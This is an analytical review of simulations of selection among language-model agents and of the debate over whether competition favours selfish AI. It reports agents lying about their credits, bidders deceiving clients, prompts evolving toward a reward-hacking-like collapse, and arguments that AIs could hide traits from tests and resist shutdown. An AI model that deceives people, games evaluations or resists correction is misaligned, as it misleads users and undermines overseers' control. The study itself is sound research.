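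The assumption that behaviour would stay the same is reasonable, at least for agents working for themselves. Each model generated almost the same amount of text in both experiments, as calculated by dividing the energy it spent by the price per token. Although the prompt stated the price, Qwen3.5-9B produced about 10,000 tokens a round when each cost 0.045 units and about 10,200 when each cost 0.015. Under the group goal, the same model spent only about half as much per round at the high price, perhaps because donations often left it with little to spend.

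### Talking, remembering and sabotage

Discussion also used energy, and for most of these agents it used more than coordination earned. Without discussion, agents chose the same job as another agent more often (21 times per run, up from 12.8 under the individual goal) and attempted fewer hard jobs. But four of the five models became more efficient, and Qwen3-8B stayed active for 27 rounds on average instead of 14.

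Each agent normally had a memory of the results of its last ten rounds. When the researchers removed it, hard jobs rose from 38% to 57% of the jobs attempted under the individual goal, and survival times generally varied more from run to run. The agents had apparently been using past failures to decide which risks to take.

Hansen and colleagues also halved the number of jobs, expecting agents to struggle, but the small models again survived every run when working for themselves. The shortage was mild, since six jobs were still enough for five agents to take one each. The agents also spent less energy choosing jobs, possibly because the list was shorter.

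In the last experiment, an agent could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times, all under the individual goal. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of goodwill, because sabotage took up an agent's whole turn and making a rival poorer added nothing to the saboteur's own energy. Agents would have had more reason to use it if their goal had been to finish ahead of the others. Agents working for themselves did, however, give more self-serving advice. They more often recommended that several others take the same job, which would split the reward, and they sometimes asked for donations.

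With five runs per setting, the difference between surviving 5 rounds and 30 is convincing, but many of the smaller differences could be chance. All five models were small by current standards, and only two were larger than the rest, so the effect of size is hard to separate from other differences between models. Other wording in the prompt could also have changed the models' choices. Because a donation could reverse deactivation, the results under the group goal are weak evidence of how these models would act if deactivation were permanent.

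### A town where agents live on credits

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models in a much less controlled setting. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which built the simulation. Five worlds of ten agents each ran for 15 days. Four worlds each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. The agents lived in a town with more than 40 locations and had over 120 tools for talking, publishing, searching the internet and voting on laws.

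An agent's energy drains constantly, and the agent dies when none is left. To recharge, it has to go home and spend "ComputeCredits". Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. It can also accept gifts or steal up to ten credits at a time. Compared with the Energy Society, an agent's energy therefore depends less on how much its model writes and more on whether it impresses its neighbours and remembers to recharge. The town hall can also vote to kill an agent.

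The rules forbid violence, theft, arson, deception and hoarding, but they are paired with prompts that partly encourage conflict. The prompts list punching and intimidation among the ways to restore "influence", one of four needs agents must maintain, but then add that physical violence is criminal. One agent's role is to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation. Akkil and colleagues say they included the tools for punching, stealing and arson to create moral dilemmas. The crime figures therefore partly measure how each model responds to mixed instructions.

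| World | Agents alive after 15 days, out of 10 | Violations, share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% |
| Mixed | 3 | about 1.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% |

The figure for the mixed world combines the paper's separate rates for the four models.

### Violence without deaths and deaths without violence

The Gemini world was the most violent, and crimes were still accumulating when the run ended, yet nobody died. A punch can't kill an agent, because the rules remove agents only when their energy runs out or the town votes against them. Sugarscape's combat rule, by contrast, removes the victim.

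The GPT-5-mini world had almost no crime, but none of its agents survived. Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, reports that they failed to take the actions they needed to survive and were all dead within seven days. They cast no votes, and less than a quarter of the town's buildings had visits from three or more agents. Inactivity seems a better explanation for their deaths than conflict.

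The Grok world looks the most like a collapse into violence. The violence began within hours, and all ten agents were dead within four days. Theft may have left some of them unable to recharge, but shortage was not the only problem. One agent held about 15 credits when it told the others that it was dying and needed one, and it never recharged.

Only 24 of the 237 crimes the paper records in the mixed world were thefts. Theft is the only kind of crime that brings in credits, so crimes such as arson and assault couldn't help agents pay for energy. These figures give only weak support to Live Science's September 2026 article *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, which presented the crimes as a means of survival.

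Some agents tried to get credits by lying. The researchers confirmed 18 messages in the Claude world in which an agent claimed to have no credits and asked for help while the records showed that it had some. They confirmed seven such messages in the mixed world, four in the Grok world and three in the Gemini world. The number of separate incidents is smaller, because one false plea sent to five agents counts as five messages. Still, the Claude world had the most confirmed deception even though it was the only world without violence or theft, so a count of crimes would have missed it.

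Generosity didn't guarantee survival either. Agents in the mixed world voluntarily transferred an average of 4.44 credits each per day, compared with 0.81 in the Claude world, but seven of them died.

### Did the agents corrupt one another?

Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 crimes. The two Claude agents committed three, whereas the Claude world had none. The Grok agents' violation rate was 0.4%, compared with 4.6% in their own world. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it. Emergence AI goes further and suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

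All three of the Claude agents' violations came from one agent, Kade, on the tenth day. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from Flora twice, in over 4,000 actions otherwise free of violations. This shows that a Claude agent can retaliate when provoked, but not that it learned to behave like a criminal.

The change in the Grok agents is larger but harder to explain. In the mixed world, Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles, and Gemini agents filled both the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, whose instructions include destabilising rivals. The Grok agents may have behaved better because they had calmer roles. But roles can't explain everything, since the Gemini agent told to create conflict broke the rules in only 0.6% of its actions.

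Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the agents may have developed some restraint. But according to the company's post, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, and three agents would commit less crime than ten even without restraint.

The two accounts also give different crime counts for the mixed world, 352 in the post and 237 in the paper. The post lists 683 crimes in the Gemini world, 183 in the Grok world and two in the GPT-5-mini world. Both accounts report no crimes in the Claude world.

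### How others received the results

The paper shows one representative run per world. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each configuration several times with the same general outcome, but don't report how much the results varied. Because the agents in a world constantly affect one another, ten agents that live or die together are closer to one observation than to ten. The researchers make no causal claims about the models and note that they chose cheaper models instead of each company's best.

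Press reports mostly relied on Emergence AI's account of the experiment. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) and *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (Desmarais) quote no outside researchers on it. The company also has a stake in the results, because it argues that AI agents need formally verified safety systems.

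Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) contains the closest thing to an expert reaction to the Emergence World results, an interview with Adam Binksmith, co-founder of the non-profit AI Digest. Binksmith does not assess the results but supports long-term studies in general, because people now hand whole tasks to AI agents. AI Digest runs a similar project, AI Village, where agents have worked together for over a year. Binksmith says AI Village is not a controlled experiment and compares it to an ecosystem that an anthropologist can study.

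Live Science also reports the makers' view that the agents had time to "evolve" distinct personalities. Here, "evolve" means that an agent's behaviour changes as its memories and relationships accumulate. Natural selection is different because it needs new agents that inherit traits from earlier ones, and the paper records no new agents in any world. The mixed world came closest to adding one. Its town hall marked as implemented a proposal to create an agent called Lux, and the survivors published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. Even if it had, its traits would have come from the proposal and not from a successful parent.

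## What evolves when bankrupt language-model agents are replaced by altered copies of successful ones?

In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, altered copies of profitable agents replace bankrupt ones, which provides the inheritance that Emergence World lacked.

### The rules of the market

Each run has 20 agents and lasts 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents get the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new five-digit numbers each time. The agents all run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their only tool submits an answer. They differ only in their system prompts, which are also the only thing they pass on.

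The original two-sentence prompt describes the model as an assistant for an arithmetic-answering service and instructs it to submit its answer with the tool. To create the 20 founders, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite this prompt "with variation". Sonnet may add or remove sentences and constraints, or change the framing. It follows the same instruction for every later copy.

Agents start with 1,000 units of currency and receive 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, they pay a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer, while tokens are free. In the token market, they pay 1 unit for every token they write, with no fines. When an agent's balance drops below zero, the simulation removes it and picks a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round. The replacement starts with a rewritten version of the parent's prompt and 1,000 units.

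The agents' prompts don't mention payment or bankruptcy, and the agents have no memory of earlier rounds and receive no feedback on whether their answers were right. The rewriting model isn't told which market it is working for. Unlike the agents in the Energy Society, these agents can't plan around the payment rule, so any trend must come from which prompts get copied, how rewriting changes them, or chance.

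### How long an agent can last

In the accuracy market, an agent gains 100 units for a correct answer and loses 400 for a wrong one. If it answers a share p of the problems correctly, its average gain per round is

100 − 500(1 − p)

which is zero at p = 0.8, so an agent breaks even at 80% correct. In the first round, agents got only 37% right. At that rate, an agent loses 215 units a round and, with average luck, goes bankrupt in the fifth round. One that is always wrong goes bankrupt in the third.

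In the token market, an agent that writes T tokens gains 100 − T units per round. With 312 tokens, about the average at the start, it has 152 units left after four rounds and goes bankrupt in the fifth. With 160 tokens, it lasts until round 17. With 100 or fewer, it never goes bankrupt.

Bankruptcy and the rule for choosing parents both favour some prompts over others. An agent that uses 90 tokens and one that uses 30 are equally safe from bankruptcy, but the first earns 10 units a round and the second earns 70. The second is therefore more likely to be among the five most profitable agents and leave copies. As a result, selection can continue to make answers much shorter than survival requires.

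In the accuracy market, ranking by profit per round can also reward luck. A newcomer that answered its only problem correctly has a profit of 100 per round, while an agent with 19 correct answers out of 20 has a profit of 75, so an agent with a poor prompt can become a parent after one lucky answer. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that kept bankruptcies and chose parents at random, so their results can't show how much bankruptcy and the choice of parents each contributed to selection.

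### What evolved

The researchers ran each market ten times, along with ten runs of a neutral control that made two random replacements per round.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left | Largest lineage's share of final agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
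| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Every run of the accuracy market ended with higher accuracy and higher token use than any run of the token market.

In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the control, which also replaced about two agents per round, so drift is a poor explanation. The accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents per round, giving lineages fewer chances to die out, yet it still ended with slightly fewer lineages than the control.

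The token market had not finished adapting by round 25. At an average of 160 tokens, its agents were still losing 60 units a round. The population persisted only because each replacement brought in another 1,000 units from outside. In a real market, an investor would have to keep supplying that money.

The inherited prompts are in ordinary English, so anyone can read what evolved. Prompts from the last rounds of the accuracy market include "You are a rigorous mathematics assistant" and "Double-check your calculations". Those from the token market include "You are a silent calculator", "Do not write a single word" and "Silence is mandatory". The researchers picked these fragments as illustrations, so typical prompts may be less extreme.

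### Why accuracy collapsed when only tokens had a price

The token market paid the same for wrong answers as for right ones, so it did not directly select for or against accuracy. Accuracy fell because it and token use are correlated traits, which tend to change together because they share a cause. Multiplying five-digit numbers takes many steps, and the researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so it could work through them only by writing them in its answer. A prompt that forbids writing out the steps saves tokens but also prevents most of the calculation.

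The token market and the accuracy market can each remove a prompt that the other would keep. Suppose one prompt leads the model to write 400 tokens and get 90% of answers right, while another leads it to write 60 tokens and get 5% right. In the token market, the agent with the first prompt loses 300 units a round and goes bankrupt in round four, while the agent with the second gains 40 units a round. In the accuracy market, the first agent gains 50 units a round on average, while the second loses 375 on average and typically goes bankrupt in round three.

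The Price equation from the first section describes the same effect. Fitness in the token market depends only on tokens, but accurate agents write more, so Cov(w, z) is negative when z stands for accuracy. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral control, so selection did not create the link.

Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the outcome resembles reward hacking, although no agent had been given a reward to exploit. They acknowledge that such agents are less likely to succeed where customers check the answers. As a follow-up, they suggest a market that charges for both errors and tokens. At the existing rates, the average agent from the end of the accuracy market would lose about 373 units a round, compared with 510 for the average agent from the token market. Both kinds would be bankrupt within three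 rounds, so the experiment would need a higher payment per answer.

### What the neutral control rules out

Selection alone does not seem to explain the rise in accuracy from 37% to 94%, because accuracy also rose by 29 percentage points in the control, about half as much. Token use rose in the control too. The rewriting model may tend to add instructions such as "work step by step", which would bias mutations towards careful answers.

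Neither change in the control was statistically significant after correction for 12 tests. The change in accuracy had a p-value of 0.039 before the correction, so a real bias remains quite possible. Part of the rise could also come from the last round's problems being easier than the first round's. All agents in a run get the same problem each round, so each condition's accuracy in the last round is based on only ten problems.

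Comparing the conditions avoids this difficulty, because they all used the same sets of problems. In the last round, the token market had far lower accuracy and token use than the control. If rewriting pushes prompts towards longer, more accurate answers, selection in that market had to overcome that effect. The accuracy market was significantly more accurate than the control (94% against 67%) but did not use significantly more tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes to selection and leave the accuracy market's rise in token use unexplained.

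The control probably exaggerates the effect of bias in the accuracy market, because the control replaced almost three times as many agents and its prompts were therefore rewritten more. But the bias may differ for prompts that a market has already shaped. A model given a prompt about a silent calculator might well make it stricter, and bias would then add to the effect of selection in the token market. Rewriting the evolved prompts several times without selection would test this.

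### Mutation bias when a language model does the rewriting

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, studied this kind of bias in computer programs. They had language models rewrite short programs that steer an agent around a grid, 300 times in a row, and kept every valid rewrite so there was no selection. They counted how many different structures each chain of rewrites produced, ignoring details such as whether the agent turned left or right.

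A conventional method, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 143 structures per chain, while the typical language-model chain produced about ten. Many chains kept returning to the same few programs, and some ended up alternating between two.

The wording of the instruction had a large and unpredictable effect. Chains averaged 140 structures when the researchers asked for a program with "exploratory modifications", but only 1.7 when they asked for one with "a small mutation applied". The number of structures also varied by model. One chain from Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same structure throughout, while one from GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced 225. However, the comparison used only one chain per model and instruction.

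Gurkan and colleagues' results suggest that a neutral control is valid only for the model and instruction it used, although rewriting a program 300 times is very different from rewriting an English prompt a few times, and they did not test what their programs did. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one instruction, and chose the instruction's wording after a pilot. A different model or instruction might have produced different variants for the markets to select from.

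*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by limiting what can mutate. Its simulated users choose a language model and an attitude for their assistants, and they tend to copy more successful users. Each trait also has a 0.25% chance of changing to a random alternative, all equally likely, so the effect of mutation is known in advance. But this method can only select from options the researchers have listed, whereas a model that rewrites agents can invent new ones, such as a silent calculator.

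### Correcting failures as well as copying successes

The rewriter in the simulated market isn't told what went wrong, but a designer can give a rewriter that information. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, did this in a market where agents cooperate on real tasks. The agents all run on the same model with different prompts, and they bid for the right to take the next step. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, so an agent can earn money by leaving the task in a state that others will pay to continue from. Agents also pay rent, and the system deletes those whose wealth becomes negative.

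Some new agents have slightly altered versions of rich agents' prompts, as in the market of Pilgrim and colleagues. The rest have a bankrupt agent's prompt that a model has amended to correct that agent's failures.

The full system averaged 52.5% on a set of financial research questions, compared with 33.5% without the altered copies of rich agents and 26.0% without the amended versions of bankrupt ones. Deliberately repairing failed agents therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as copying successful prompts, and only the copying resembles natural selection.

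The gains were also less consistent than the main results suggest. On a mathematics test, agents limited to short outputs improved as a group from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but the average across runs was 43.9%. A single agent without that limit scored 51.9%.

### Inherited advice in a donation game

An earlier experiment selected among strategies that agents wrote for themselves. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a donation game for 12 rounds. In each round, agents met in pairs, and one could give some of its resources to the other, which received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could not expect repayment from its partner, but it could see how much that partner had given in the previous round.

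After the game, the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents replaced the rest. Each new agent received the survivors' strategies as advice, along with their scores and instructions to modify the advice. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no reliable change with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly with GPT-4o. Even Claude's agents established cooperation in only three of their five runs. In those three, first-generation agents donated an average of 50% to 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population must start above some threshold of generosity for cooperation to develop. But with only five runs, the three successful ones would also have the three highest starting donations one time in ten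 by chance alone.

It is not obvious that selection caused the rise in cooperation, because generous agents fall behind unless others reward them enough. In six generations of the most successful Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, which suggests that other agents sometimes rewarded generosity enough.

Mutation bias could also explain the trend. In the same run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had received, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. If Claude tends to make any strategy more generous when revising it, donations can rise without selection. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this and say that a proper test would compare new agents' strategies against a fixed population. A control with randomly chosen survivors would also help.

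The agents could also adapt on purpose. They were prompted to maximise their resources and told that the best-performing half would survive. Unlike agents in the simulated market, a new agent could read the most successful strategies, work out why they had succeeded and improve on them.

### When moral types compete

A simulation can leave out rewriting. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a prehistoric society in which children inherit a parent's moral type unchanged. This rules out mutation bias, but it also prevents new types from appearing.

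Each run starts with eight agents, two of each of four types, and lasts up to 80 steps. Universal agents care about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who would care about them in return, kin-focused agents about their families, and selfish agents only about themselves. The agents gather plants, hunt, share, fight and rob. They die when their health reaches zero or they turn 20. Since the founders start at age 10, a type needs at least four generations of descendants to last all 80 steps.

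Most runs used GPT-5-mini. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at the end.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Half as much food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation is the main driver of survival and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. They argue that universal agents succeeded when types were hidden because they didn't need to judge others. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperators for selfish agents and refused to work with them.

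These explanations fit the agents' recorded reasoning, but the counts are small. With two founders per type, a few early deaths can eliminate a type by chance, and the study has no neutral control to show how often that would happen. The success of kin-focused agents, whose cooperation is fairly narrow, in the baseline is the best-supported result because they also came out ahead in seven of eight runs with Qwen-3.5 and five of eight with Kimi-K2.5.

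Selfish agents lasted to the end in only four of 20 runs, partly because of how the researchers defined them. Newborns start with 3 health points, compared with a maximum of 40 for adults, and usually need food from their parents to survive. The researchers prompted selfish agents to have as many children as possible but not to help them. Kin-focused agents may also rob and kill outsiders, but they feed their children. Comparing the two types therefore measures the effect of parental care as much as that of selfishness towards strangers.

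The prompts also influenced how agents treated one another. Unless types were hidden, each agent could see the others' moral types and read in its prompt that these reliably determined behaviour. In one run with scarce food, a reciprocal agent proposed on the first step that the group eliminate the two selfish agents once it had built up its health. Scarcity may have contributed to this plan, but the labels identified the targets before those agents had done anything.

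### When agents rewrite their own instructions

A population can change without selection if its members learn. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-evolution" for learning by individual agents. Two agents bid for a contract, and a client chooses between them based on what they say. Each bidder has a private profile that typically falls short of the client's needs. A junior web developer, for example, is cheap enough but needs 21 days for a job due in 14. Afterwards, an agent reviews the result and rewrites its own instructions once. No agent is removed, and none inherits another's instructions.

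In the setting where the prompt neither allowed nor forbade deception, the six models' win rates were 2–10% before the rewrite and 20–48% after it. The share of sessions in which a bidder made at least one false claim rose from 84–94% to 90–98%, and false claims made up a larger share of the bidders' statements. Almost every bidder was already deceiving the client before it had learned anything, although Ying and colleagues describe the result as the spontaneous emergence of deception. The client could not check the claims, and bidders faced no penalty for lying.

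The rise in win rates is hard to interpret. Before the rewrite, the two competing bidders' win rates added up to at most 16%, although the client's prompt required it to choose one. Win rates also rose several-fold while the share of deceptive sessions rose only a little, so other changes in the instructions may have mattered more than deception. The results with guidance towards honesty are also inconclusive, because Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract after receiving it but still made more than five false claims per session.

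Ying and colleagues also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that a rare alternative can't spread when almost everyone is deceptive. Testing that would require replacing losing bidders with new ones that inherit the winners' instructions, and adding a few honest bidders to see whether their share grows. Deception would persist only if deceptive bidders kept winning more often than honest ones. The experiment had few honest bids for that comparison because at least 84% of sessions contained false claims from the start.

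## Does natural selection act on real AI systems in the way the simulations assume?

In the simulations, researchers decide what agents inherit and what removes them. Hendrycks (2023), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will shape real AI systems in a similar way, whether or not anyone wants it to. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it usually produces selfish behaviour. The paper expects companies and armed forces to spread agents that deceive people, gather power and resist shutdown.

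### From competition to selfish traits

Hendrycks begins with Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems will vary because their users have different needs. A company might adapt an agent to maximise profit, while an army might adapt one for defence. Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention, requires only that new systems resemble earlier ones. Developers can copy a model, modify it, train another model on its output, or reuse the architecture and data that worked before. Web browsers show the same pattern, although they don't reproduce. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built its replacement on the technology behind Chrome, a more successful rival.

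AI systems differ in fitness because competing firms and states copy the ones that serve them best. Useful systems spread, but so may systems that only appear useful, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. Hendrycks also argues that operators are more likely to switch off a system that is easy to remove than one a company has built into its daily operations, which leaves the latter as the basis for later systems.

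The argument that selection favors selfish traits relies on an example of two companies. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other, less scrupulous, tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and sometimes more, so it should perform better overall. Careful companies then lose business unless they relax their rules too. Competition also pushes companies to check their agents less, and once AI systems design their own successors, human intentions matter little.

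The size of this advantage depends on enforcement. Suppose the law-abiding agent earns 100 units a month and the lawbreaking one earns 110, but the lawbreaker's owner loses 200 units in fines and lost contracts each time the authorities catch it. If they catch it in more than one month in twenty, breaking the law doesn't pay. Hendrycks accepts that regulation and coordination could change what competition rewards, so his argument gives reason to expect selfish agents only where such measures are weak.

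Hendrycks also defines "selfish" broadly, as any behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends anything. An AI that takes over a person's job can count as selfish because companies then run more copies of it. Many useful and harmless products would count too. Showing that selection favours selfishness in this sense doesn't show that it favours deception or a drive for power.

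Hamilton's rule supports Hendrycks's doubt that the usual routes to altruism would protect people. Exact copies of an AI system have a relatedness of 1, so selection can favour helping a copy whenever the copy gains more than the helper loses. The rule gives no comparable reason for selection to favour helping humans. Selection could therefore produce agents that cooperate closely with one another and still treat people as Hendrycks fears.

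### Who does the selecting?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich gave the most detailed reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions (variation, heredity and differences in reproduction), but point out that dog breeding meets them too. A breeder who kills aggressive puppies and breeds from gentle ones ends up with dogs that are the opposite of selfish.

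Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test, AI systems are still domesticated. People chose what to build and release as GPT-5; it did not emerge from competition among varied copies that GPT-4 made of itself. Hendrycks treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that Lewontin's conditions can hold under either kind of selection, but they argue that the difference is crucial to which traits spread.

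The traits that spread under domestication depend on what the breeders want, so a domesticated animal or AI system isn't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

Companies that select AI systems as breeders select animals may not get the traits they want, because competition for customers may spread traits that none of them chose. Boudry and Friederich respond that competition has made flying safer. Passengers value safety, regulators enforce it, and an airline with a bad record loses business. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But a customer may never learn that an AI system gave a false answer, whereas a plane crash is hard to hide.

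Pilgrim and colleagues simulated a token market that spread an unwanted trait. Accuracy collapsed because only tokens had a price. They note that the agents resemble the selfish systems Hendrycks describes, although no agent pursued its own interest. They also point out that most real AI systems charge for tokens or limit them, so some pressure towards short answers exists outside the simulation.

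Harmful traits can therefore spread without selfishness. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao titled a 2026 paper *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, and Pilgrim and colleagues list it among the warnings about uncontrolled AI evolution.

### Does breeding for ability weaken control?

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think breeder scenarios could turn into ecosystem ones because developers select AI systems for intelligence.

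Farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect human control over their reproduction. By contrast, Müller and colleagues expect selection for intelligence to make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. They add that an organism doesn't need superior intelligence to exploit another. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the mammals it infects.

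Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and that these programs are no harder to control than before. This is good evidence that skill alone doesn't create a drive to escape. It is weaker evidence about general agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, however skilled it becomes. An agent that can write code and use the internet has more ways to cause harm if selection or training gives it the wrong tendencies.

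Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights (its stored parameters) are public. Even if the model's developer selected for docility, a social media company may prefer versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may prefer versions that evade filters. Boudry answers that these people are still breeders, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that one type will take over, just as it led dog breeds to diverge.

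That answer works for traits that buyers disagree about. But nearly all buyers prefer a cheaper system, so many independent choices could still push AI systems in the same direction. Boudry is right that harm from attention-seeking or criminal systems would come from human intentions, but that has more to do with who is responsible than with which systems will spread.

### Can breeders be deceived?

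Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI system that understands how developers select it could hide the traits they want to eliminate. They find this close to circular, because a system with something to hide must already be selfish. They say natural selection would be responsible only if deception increased over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

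The process can start without a selfish system. Ofria's experiment in Avida unintentionally selected for organisms that copied themselves fast only outside the test, though the organisms had no motives to hide. A program that lacks the unwanted trait and one that merely doesn't show it during the test both pass, so both survive. Ofria could see the problem in the main population's copying rate. An AI developer would also need to measure how systems behave in use, which is much harder when the trait is dishonesty rather than speed.

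Boudry takes rising scores on alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended, as a sign that domestication is working. But the scores would also rise if developers were selecting models that are good at passing tests, so determining whether models are really improving requires evidence from outside the tests.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which limits their ability to find rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails badly once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of showing no failure, but a million tasks a day would produce about ten failures.

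In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true but says it has always been true of breeding, since people selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because breeding has also made some potato varieties poisonous by reactivating a dormant gene, an example Boudry and Friederich themselves mention. A flawed model could harm more people than a bad crop, because a single model can run in millions of places at once.

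Boudry also denies that language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth with misleading wing patterns leaves more offspring because the patterns fool predators, but a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives people. In Boudry's view, models only continue the kinds of story they learned from training text, which is also the explanation of survival behaviour discussed earlier.

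The claim that nothing depends on it is too strong. If users prefer a model that flatters them, its developer earns more and has a reason to train the next model the same way. This feedback resembles the moth's, except that it works through people's decisions. Developers can also reverse it by retraining a model when they discover that it misleads users, which Boudry says they always do. Whether deception spreads therefore depends on how often developers discover it.

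### What real AI systems inherit

Most of a model's abilities come from gradient descent, a training method that repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors or increase its reward. It normally works on one model, not a population of competing variants, and it calculates which adjustments should help instead of trying random ones. Training can reward behaviour that the designers did not intend, so it can produce some of the traits that worry Hendrycks, but it isn't natural selection. Selection happens between training runs, when developers decide which models, data and methods to keep.

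Models can also inherit traits by learning from one another's output. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that a simple learner retrained on its parent's output follows the Wright-Fisher process, a standard model of genetic drift. Rare kinds of output disappear by chance over generations, without any competition. Adding verified real data restores variety, as immigration does in a biological population.

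How much variety is preserved depends on the number of real examples, not their share of the training data. A hundred real examples should therefore preserve about as much variety in a training set of 10,000 as in one of 1,000. Drift alone can change a series of models, so a trend from one release to the next is weak evidence of selection.

Boudry and Friederich argue that selection has less influence when developers borrow from several lineages or redesign a system from scratch. Redesign does weaken the comparison with evolution by small random changes. Borrowing is less of a problem for it, because bacteria also exchange genes and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. When Gilestro merged specialised language models in a way that kept each one's strongest contribution, the merged model outperformed every parent, but training a new model on the average of its parents' outputs cancelled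 the benefit of having several parents. Combining lineages can therefore speed up adaptation or prevent it, depending on the method.

The table compares two of the simulations with the way people develop and use AI systems.

| | Tierra | Simulated market | Developers' models | Agents built on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Program code | System prompts | Parameters, data, architecture | Prompts, tools, memory |
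| What is inherited | Code copied with errors | Rewritten prompts | Reused parameters, data and methods | Copied or edited text and code |
| Who chooses | Nobody directly | Payment rule and profit ranking | Developers, customers, regulators | Developers and users |
| Length of a generation | About 800 steps for the ancestor | One round or more | Usually months | Minutes to months |
| Is removal permanent? | Yes | Yes | Rarely, if the weights are stored | Rarely, if someone keeps the files |

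Selection changes a population more slowly when generations are longer. In the first section, a variant with a 10% advantage took about 48 generations to grow from 1% to half of the population. With three model releases a year, that would take 16 years, while agents that produced a new generation every hour would need two days. Hendrycks expects AI systems that rewrite their own code to go through generations even faster.

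Human choice spreads a better model much faster than the rule predicts, because a company that finds one model slightly better than another can move all its users to it within a day. But a trait that nobody is looking for has fewer generations to build up.

A popular model may run as millions of copies, but they have no inherited differences for selection to act on, and ending one conversation doesn't remove a variant. A single business decision can replace all of a model's copies, so chance affects a market with twenty competing models much as it affects a population of twenty agents, even if each model has a million copies.

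### When developers retire a model

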